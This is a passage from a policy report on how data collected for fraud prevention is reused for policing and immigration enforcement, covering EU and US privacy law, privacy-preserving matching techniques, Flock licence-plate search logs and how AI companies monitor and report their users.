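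The word "sole" makes this exception narrower than the one for fraud. If a company checked selfies against passports and also let police search those selfies for faces from street cameras, the exception would not cover the police searches. A search for duplicate accounts, like ID.me's, is harder to classify because it does more than confirm one claimed identity, but the user takes part by submitting a selfie, so the search may not count as "remote" either.

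#### Who is responsible after a change of purpose

Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026.

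The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That is fair to a software firm that never wanted to supply the police, but it leaves the new provider responsible for a model whose training it may be unable to examine. In that case, the new provider would have to build another system or drop the plan to comply with the law.

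*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern, which makes it harder to tell when somebody has changed it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

#### When the rules apply

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

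The bans on social scoring and on certain crime predictions have applied since 2 February 2025, and their enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The high-risk rules for the eight listed areas, including Article 25, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028.

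### A bank's fraud model in police hands

Suppose a bank in the EU has used a model since 2024 to block payments made with stolen cards. The model is not used to assess whether anyone can repay a loan, so it is outside the high-risk list. The police then ask the bank to help adapt it to rank customers by how likely they are to be dealing drugs.

The GDPR applies from the first day a bank uses payment data to look for drug dealers as well as to stop card theft. The new purpose is almost certainly incompatible with the original one, so the bank would need a national law that authorises it. The two purposes are only loosely linked, customers gave the bank their data to have an account, payments can reveal illness or religion, and customers could face a police investigation. Replacing names with codes would not help much, because the police need the names.

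The GDPR's preamble allows a company to report possible crimes to the authorities "in individual cases", or in several cases that concern the same criminal act. A bank may therefore tell the police about a customer whose account it believes a drug gang is using, but this is very different from ranking all its customers.

How the AI Act treats the software depends on details of the new use:

| Use of the software | Treatment under the AI Act | Applies from |
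|---|---|---|
| The bank stops payments that look like card theft | Not high-risk | – |
| The software looks only for transaction patterns that suggest money laundering | Not high-risk, according to the draft guidelines | – |
| Police combine transactions with personal data to profile customers as possible suspects | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Police predict that a customer will commit crimes solely from a profile | Banned | 2 February 2025 |

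The last two rows are hard to separate. Under the draft, a prediction does not rest "solely" on profiling if it supports a human assessment that already relies on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. If the police already suspect a customer and the software helps them weigh the evidence, the use is high-risk. If the software produces the suspicion by ranking every customer, the use would come close to being banned. The police could argue that an unusual transfer is itself a verifiable fact, and a court would have to decide whether it is linked closely enough to a crime.

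If the use is lawful but high-risk, whoever changed the model's purpose becomes the provider of that system, in place of the software firm that built the model. That would be the police if they adapted it themselves, or the bank if it adapted the model and supplied it to them. The new provider must manage the risks, examine the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, test accuracy, provide for human oversight, complete a conformity assessment and register the system. Those duties are demanding when the model was trained on labels that describe card thieves.

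If the police put the system into service in January 2028, the duties apply immediately. If they do so in November 2027, an exception for existing systems may apply. As the draft describes it, the Act covers such systems only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must in any case comply by 2 August 2030. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the 2026 amendments clarified who benefits from this grace period. Starting earlier might therefore let an agency delay compliance by more than two and a half years.

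An intelligence agency might avoid the Act entirely, since the Act excludes systems used only for national security. If the police also used the system, the Act would cover it.

#### Who would notice?

Customers probably would not, any more than the drivers whom Border Patrol's targeting teams flag.

Regulators would depend largely on the new provider recognising that it had become a provider. Police systems go into a part of the EU's register that the public cannot see. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that providers must still register systems that fall within a listed use but are exempt because they pose little risk. The bank's original model was never within a listed use, so the register would have no earlier entry to compare with the police version.

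The bank's data protection officer and the software firm's support staff are the people most likely to notice the new use. The bank must involve the officer in data protection matters, and the officer can advise it to refuse. But no rule guarantees that the software firm will hear about the new use.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Privacy Act covers federal agencies and the records they retrieve by a person's name or identifying number. It protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so an immigrant without legal status whom ICE is trying to find cannot use it. An agency's search of a data broker's database also generally falls outside the Act until the agency copies the result into its files.

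An agency needs written consent to disclose a record, unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies. The law enforcement exception is fairly strict, because the head of the requesting agency must specify the record and the investigation in writing. The "routine use" exception suits large transfers better, because once an agency has published a notice of the use, it can disclose records without a separate request for each.

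Courts have differed over how closely a routine use must fit the purpose for which the information was collected. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), naval investigators had sent a file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia required some meaningful convergence between the reasons for collecting and disclosing the information, and found the disclosure incompatible. In a 1993 case about postal workers, the appeals court in Washington suggested a weaker test, under which a disclosure is compatible unless it would frustrate the original purpose. Checking voters against Social Security records would be hard to justify under the first test but could pass the second, because it would not interfere with paying pensions.

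The remedies are weak. In 2002 investigators looking for medically unfit pilots gave the Social Security Administration details of about 45,000 licensed pilots, to find those drawing disability benefits. One pilot, Stanmore Cooper, had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation authorities. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement, then sued over the exchange of his records. A trial court agreed that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act. But the Supreme Court ruled in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that the Act's "actual damages" do not include mental or emotional distress, so he could not recover damages for his distress.

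People who want to stop a programme therefore also rely on other laws. According to the D.C. Circuit, the SAVE plaintiffs also invoked the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. Even a successful Privacy Act claim may not stop a programme, because when the Supreme Court granted a stay in that case, it treated section 1373 as probably overriding other federal limits on disclosure.

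### The 1988 matching law

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act after a decade of searches like Project Match. An agency that wants to match records must sign a written agreement with the agency that supplies them. The agreement must state:

- the purpose and the legal authority
- the expected results, with a specific estimate of any savings
- the records and data fields involved, their approximate number, and the start and end dates
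- how the agencies will notify people and verify the results
- how long they will keep the records, and how they will secure and destroy them
- limits on copying the records or passing them on
- what is known about the records' accuracy.

A board of senior officials in each agency reviews the agreement, which lasts at most 18 months and can be extended for a year without a new review if nothing changes. An agency may not cut someone's benefits because of a match until it has checked the information, told the person and given them a chance to contest it. Several of these terms restrict reuse directly and are more specific than anything in ICE's published contracts with Palantir.

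The law's weakness is its definition of a matching programme, which covers comparisons that check eligibility for federal benefits, recover debts under federal benefit programmes, or use federal personnel and payroll records. Project Match would qualify on two of these grounds. A search of state voter lists for noncitizens appears not to qualify, because voting is not a federal benefit. A search of Medicaid records for the addresses of people whom ICE wants to arrest also appears not to qualify. The law therefore gives people a right to contest a match if they are suspected of receiving an overpayment, but not if officials intend to deport them.

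Congress has also exempted some anti-fraud searches from the law. A 2010 amendment exempted certain health department matches aimed at fraud, waste and abuse, and the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 exempted matches that inspectors general conduct in audits and investigations. Investigators had reasonably complained that they might need consent from the agency they were investigating before they could compare its records. Congress could have removed only the need for approval, but the exemptions removed the whole matching agreement, including its limits on copying and keeping records.

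### State privacy laws

About 20 American states have general privacy laws that apply to businesses. These typically let residents see their data, have it deleted and refuse its sale, with exceptions for fraud prevention and security.

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets a business refuse to delete information that it needs to ensure "security and integrity", which includes resisting fraud and helping to prosecute those responsible, as long as the use is reasonably necessary and proportionate. The state's Delete Act lets a resident send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers must begin processing those requests in August 2026. But the Delete Act keeps the fraud exception and excludes brokers to the extent that the federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws cover them. The credit header data that ICE accesses through CLEAR may therefore remain available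 after a deletion request.

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, which many other states have imitated, has a wider exception. It does not restrict a company's ability to prevent or respond to fraud, identity theft, harassment or "any illegal activity". Companies may also cooperate with police over conduct they reasonably believe may be illegal.

Under the Virginia law, a company that relies on an exception may process the data only for purposes the law lists, unless another part of the law allows other uses. This limits advertising, for instance, but it restricts transfers to the police much less, because cooperation with the police is on the list. The law does not cover government agencies or most financial institutions, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

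### How far a fraud exception needs to reach

Like the opt-out in the financial privacy law, notice and deletion rights need a fraud exception because a thief would otherwise use them to erase evidence or learn that the bank suspects fraud.

That argument does not justify later reuse. The thief gains nothing if the law stops an employer from using the bank's fraud records to choose staff, or an immigration officer from using them to choose a house to visit. Yet American laws often let a company refuse to delete a record because of fraud while leaving it fairly free to disclose that record. The AI Act's exceptions depend on a system's purpose when its provider puts it on the market, although Article 25 will eventually cover changes to that purpose. The GDPR separates retention and reuse best, because purpose limitation still applies to data that a company collects to fight fraud.

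Defenders of broad exceptions argue that a search for one crime can uncover another. A bank looking for stolen cards may find a trafficker moving victims' wages, and they say it should not have to wait for a new statute before calling the police. A vague compatibility test may also lead lawyers to advise against lawful sharing, a problem that Britain's list of approved purposes reduces. Legislators also cannot foresee every method fraudsters will use, so a narrow definition of fraud prevention could soon be out of date.

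These are good reasons to let organisations report particular suspected crimes, but much weaker reasons to allow bulk searches, which officials plan in advance, leaving time for a legislature to vote. The GDPR's preamble makes a similar distinction between individual cases and general transfers.

Congress has considered two narrower approaches. A 2024 draft of the American Privacy Rights Act would have let companies use data to fight fraud, but not sell it to government bodies under that exception. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying certain records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The bill focused on data from phones and online services, so it might not have covered an address from a credit header.

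Legislators could also copy the clause in Virginia's law and shorten the list of permitted purposes, so that data kept under a fraud exception could be used only to prevent fraud and report specific crimes. Companies would then have to record which exception applied to each piece of data when they obtained it. A bank could do this for its own fraud records, but it would be much harder for a broker that merges records from hundreds of sources into one profile, and brokers would probably object to the cost.

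## Which safeguards make reuse harder?

A shorter list of permitted purposes limits what a company may do with records it already holds. An agency can also set up a check so that it never receives the records, which leaves much less to reuse later.

### Answering yes or no

Suppose a city offers a heating grant to households with an income below $30,000, and Maria applies. The city could ask the tax agency for her tax return. It would then hold her income, employer, address and husband's name, and any official with access to the file could use them for something else. Instead, the city could send her name and date of birth and ask whether her household's income is below $30,000, and the tax agency could reply "yes" or "no". The city would learn what it needs to decide on the grant and almost nothing more.

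A series of such answers can still amount to a record. The city could ask whether Maria earns less than $15,000, then whether she earns less than $22,500, and keep halving the range. After 15 questions it would know her income to the dollar. The tax agency therefore has to fix the question in advance and refuse repeats. It also learns that Maria has asked for help with her heating bills, so its log of questions needs protection too.

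A "no" without an explanation is hard to challenge. If Maria lost her job in March, a check against last year's tax return gives the wrong answer, and nobody at the city can see why. H.R. 8463 would exempt such checks from the matching rules that let people contest a result.

India's Aadhaar fingerprint check gives this kind of yes-or-no answer. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a service run by China's Ministry of Public Security that normally tells an app only that a user is genuine. It also gives each app a different code for the same user, so two apps cannot use the codes to compare customers. Specially authorised government agencies can still obtain the user's name. The service holds the full identities, so a change of policy is enough to release them.

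### Matching lists without showing them

Two organisations sometimes need to compare whole lists, such as when a benefits agency wants to know which claimants also appear on a bank's list of proven fraudsters. If both sides use the same public formula to replace each Social Security number with a code, the bank can decode the agency's list by running the formula on all one billion possible numbers.

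*Private set intersection* solves this by adding a secret on each side. Both organisations turn an identity number into a starting number, raise it to a secret power and keep only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number. Suppose the prime is 23, one person's starting number is 5, the agency's secret power is 3 and the bank's is 7. The agency computes 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, and sends the 10 to the bank. The bank raises 10 to the power of 7 and gets a remainder of 14. The bank also computes 5⁷, which leaves 17, and sends that to the agency, which cubes it and gets a remainder of 14 too. The results match because the order of the two steps doesn't matter. A different person, with a starting number of 6, ends up as 4. Real systems use far larger numbers, and neither side can test guesses about the other's list without knowing the other's secret.

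Google has used a related technique since 2019 to warn people about stolen passwords. In its first trial, it compared 21 million logins with more than 4 billion stolen usernames and passwords, without learning what the users had typed, and found that 1.5% of the logins matched. The trial showed that private matching can run at scale, but it didn't measure how much benefit fraud the technique would catch.

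The method needs far more computing than an ordinary lookup, and it finds only exact matches, so it misses misspelt names. A dishonest participant could also put every possible number on its own list and learn the other side's entire list, so somebody has to limit the size of the lists and check that they are genuine.

Private matching also tends to miss organised rings. Suppose a gang files 40 claims with ten agencies, using 40 stolen identities and the same three phones. Every name belongs to a real, eligible person, so each agency's check gives the right answer and the agency pays. The agencies could match encrypted phone numbers too, but only if they had thought of comparing phones. Pooled records, like those the Treasury screens, let analysts look for connections that nobody anticipated. The same flexibility makes a pool attractive for other purposes, so an agency that wants to catch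 rings has to accept some risk of reuse.

### Proofs that stay on the phone

A phone that unlocks with its owner's face stores the face template on the device. When the owner logs in to a bank, the phone compares the face with the template and sends the bank a digital signature, not a picture, so police who demand the bank's database will find no faces to search. Woodruff and colleagues point out that this does not protect the template if someone takes the phone.

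Keeping templates on customers' phones works well for recognising returning customers. But it prevents the bank from comparing customers with one another, so the bank would miss the duplicate accounts that ID.me's search was meant to catch.

A *digital credential* is a statement that an authority has signed and a person keeps on their phone. It can prove one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing the address printed on a driving licence. But if the phone presents the same signature every time, two shops can compare signatures and tell that they served the same person.

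The European Union's planned identity wallet has this weakness, according to He and colleagues. EU law forbids the authorities that issue credentials from tracking how people use them without explicit authorisation. But the wallet's specified formats reuse the same signature, so an issuer who sees a transaction could recognise the user. The researchers helped to build a rival system, which gives them a reason to emphasise the flaw, but other engineers can check it in the specification.

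Issuing many single-use copies of a credential, each with a different signature, stops shops from tracing a user by comparing signatures, though an issuer who cooperates with the shops could still do so. A *zero-knowledge proof* offers more protection because it proves that a valid signature exists without showing it. In 2025 Google announced that its Wallet app would use such proofs for age checks.

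Credentials that nobody can link are also easier to lend or sell. He et al. expect their system to produce a market in verified accounts, as every earlier real-name scheme has. They admit that a platform cannot permanently ban anyone if it does not know its users' identities.

### If the law changes

The system that He and colleagues describe is for AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, for instance by buying things. It was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The police ministry knows who each user is but not which agents they own. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which agents belong to the same user but not the user's name. To trace a harmful agent to a person, a legal authority must compel both.

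He and colleagues acknowledge that no software refuses an improper order and that the person does not learn of the trace. Each body keeps its own log, and at present no overseer can combine the two, so the split that protects users also prevents a complete audit. Above all, He and colleagues conclude that "if the legal framework expands, so does tracing", so officials might begin by tracing serious crimes and later trace minor offences or civil disputes.

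The same applies to any technical gate. The tax agency that answers questions about Maria's income could answer questions about her citizenship next year if a new law allowed it. Not collecting data is a stronger protection than guarding it, because a new law can open records that an agency already stores, including those from before the law. If the agency never collected them, the law can only order it to start collecting them, which costs money and attracts attention.

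He and colleagues propose three institutional defences: an independent overseer with real enforcement power, regular reviews with expiry dates, and published totals of how often officials trace people. American experience with licence-plate cameras gives some idea of how well such controls work.

### The licence-plate logs

The company Flock Safety operates more than 120,000 roadside cameras that record the license plates of passing cars. It sells them to fight crimes such as car theft, not fraud, but its search logs are the best evidence of what happens when outsiders can see how officials use a database. Police can search other agencies' cameras across the country. Every agency whose cameras are searched gets a log entry with the time, the number of cameras searched and the officer's stated reason. Journalists and residents have obtained many of these logs through public-records requests.

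404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* was based on the search log of one town, Danville, Illinois. The log contained more than 4,000 searches that police around the country had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration purpose. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, so neither its purchasing records nor Flock's would have revealed this use.

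Another search came from Johnson County, Texas, with the note "had an abortion, search for female". It covered 83,345 cameras, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The police said they were looking for a missing person, but EFF later obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and consulted prosecutors about possible charges. Among more than 12 million logged searches, EFF also found hundreds connected with political protests.

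Public exposure changed how the network operated. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* reported that Flock had stopped outside agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia, after the earlier stories and a new Virginia law. Flock also paused its pilots with federal agencies. According to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, one police department had not realised it was sharing data with the border agency. Illinois's secretary of state found that this access had broken state law, according to a City of Berkeley (2026) document. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that sues over such cameras, notes in its database that officials in Pflugerville, Texas, shut down the city's cameras after a resident's request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access.

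All of this happened after the searches, so the logs could limit further reuse but could not protect the woman in the Texas case. The logs also depend on officers giving honest reasons. EFF found scores of entries that stated only "investigation". Flock introduced a filter to block forbidden purposes, but officers discovered that it accepted "hehehe" as a reason, according to ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026). 404 Media's *Police Told to Be as Vague as Permissible* reports that police received advice to be vague about their reasons after the logs became public.

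Openness can itself expose sensitive information. Some departments released logs without removing the plate numbers, and a website called HaveIBeenFlocked made more than 2.3 million plates searchable. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that this also exposed active investigations. Flock responded by removing officers' names, plates and free-text reasons from the logs of outside searches, according to a company email quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (2026).

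That change protects suspects' privacy, but it also hides abuse. In Milwaukee, an officer allegedly searched nearly 180 times for a romantic partner and the partner's ex. The case came to light only because the two victims looked up their own plates on the website. A yes-or-no service could tell drivers, after a delay long enough to protect investigations, whether anyone had searched for their plate.

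### Retention, audits, expiry dates and penalties

In August 2026 Flock announced it would cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. The company reports 20 billion scans a month, so the stored total would fall from about 20 billion to under 5 billion. The loss to investigators should be small, since Flock says roughly 90% of searches happen within a week of the scan. Short retention prevents police from reconstructing where somebody drove months earlier, but it does little to stop an officer from finding out where a car is today, which is often what ICE needs.

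Agencies can also exceed the limit, keeping scans for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). A new "Evidence Mode" will preserve data tied to a case for longer, and the ACLU warns that, depending on how it works, this could keep a great deal of data about people not suspected of anything. A deletion date also doesn't help once another agency has copied the data, as happened with the Medicaid records.

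Flock will also require every agency to use software that flags unusual searches, such as repeated lookups of one plate. Only about a third of its 7,000 police customers had turned it on voluntarily. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that Savannah's police department fired six employees after using the software. *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse* (FOX 5 Atlanta, 2026) reports that two officers in Gwinnett County, Georgia, faced charges within three months of the department gaining access to it, and that officers there must now ask a supervisor to run each search.

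These cases do not show how many abuses the software misses. No independent body has evaluated it, and Flock keeps its criteria secret so that officers cannot evade them. The review it triggers is internal, and in some towns the police chief administers the system. Some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over misuse. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists dozens of cases, most of which surfaced because a victim complained. Only a few began with an internal investigation. This is a reason to give the audit to someone outside the department who can suspend access.

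Nearly all the officers on the Institute's list lost their jobs and faced criminal charges. Such penalties may well deter stalking, but they are much less likely to deter official reuse. An officer who runs a search on ICE's behalf at a colleague's request is not breaking the department's rules unless a local law or policy forbids it.

Expiry dates address official reuse more directly because they force a legislature to decide again whether to keep a power. But the legislature can renew it unchanged. Section 702, a US law that allows the NSA to collect communications, was approaching its expiry date in spring 2026 when lawmakers proposed what EFF calls a "clean extension", without the reforms that Congress had had two years to negotiate. An expiry date works best when legislators also have logs and audits of how officials used the power.

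### How AI companies monitor their users

Companies that run chatbots have built monitoring systems much like a bank's. Software scores conversations for signs of misuse, staff review some of them, and the company may close an account or contact the police. Many of the results are what users would expect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation after which the company banned a group of accounts and published what they had done.

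OpenAI's tool for finding images of child sexual abuse, released in November 2026, has a narrow purpose. It gives each image a score to guide human reviewers. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that in early tests with partner companies, the tool flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, which makes each flag almost twice as likely to be right. This is valuable evidence on false alarms, though it comes from OpenAI and its partners.

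Monitoring conversations is broader because it can affect users whose chats show no violent intent. OpenAI is working to apply stricter limits on weapons information to such users when it predicts that they are under 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This age estimate is a behavioural profile. It can also lead to identity verification, since OpenAI said in 2025 that it might ask some users for an identity document to confirm their age. It already required one from organisations that wanted access to some of its advanced models.

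AI companies limit how long they keep conversations, but make exceptions for suspected misuse. Anthropic's privacy documentation in 2025 allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its software had flagged them as violations, and to keep the resulting scores for up to seven. A score could therefore remain for five years after the conversation needed to check it was deleted. Courts can also override deletion rules. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, because publishers including The New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order covered new conversations until late September.

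OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also gave no breakdown by type of case. The number is small for a service that had about 800 million weekly users a year earlier, roughly one referral for every 4 million users. American banks, by contrast, file millions of suspicious activity reports a year. OpenAI's figure does not show how many conversations staff read to find those cases, or how many referrals were mistaken.

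Anthropic voluntarily reported two users to police within six weeks, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa found no published threshold for such reports. One of the users, a woman in Florida, faces a felony charge over violent ideas she described to the company's chatbot, Claude, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The other allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

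Companies also face criticism when they stay silent. In February 2026 it emerged that, months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account without alerting the police. Banks' reporting duties at least appear in a statute. A published threshold for alerting the police would let users know the company's rule and let critics judge whether the company had followed it, though it would not settle every such case.

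OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) promise monitoring "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes", but outsiders have little means of checking this. Neither company appears to have an outside auditor with the power to suspend its monitoring, or a public expiry date for any part of it. Open logs like Flock's would be the wrong remedy because they could expose private conversations. Published totals would be safer, and *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to issue a Community Safety Report in 2027. To help check reuse, the report would have to count the conversations that staff read as well as those they passed on.

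A company could retrain its monitoring software on new examples to look for leaks to journalists, just as it could retrain a fraud model. Users would see no difference on their screens.
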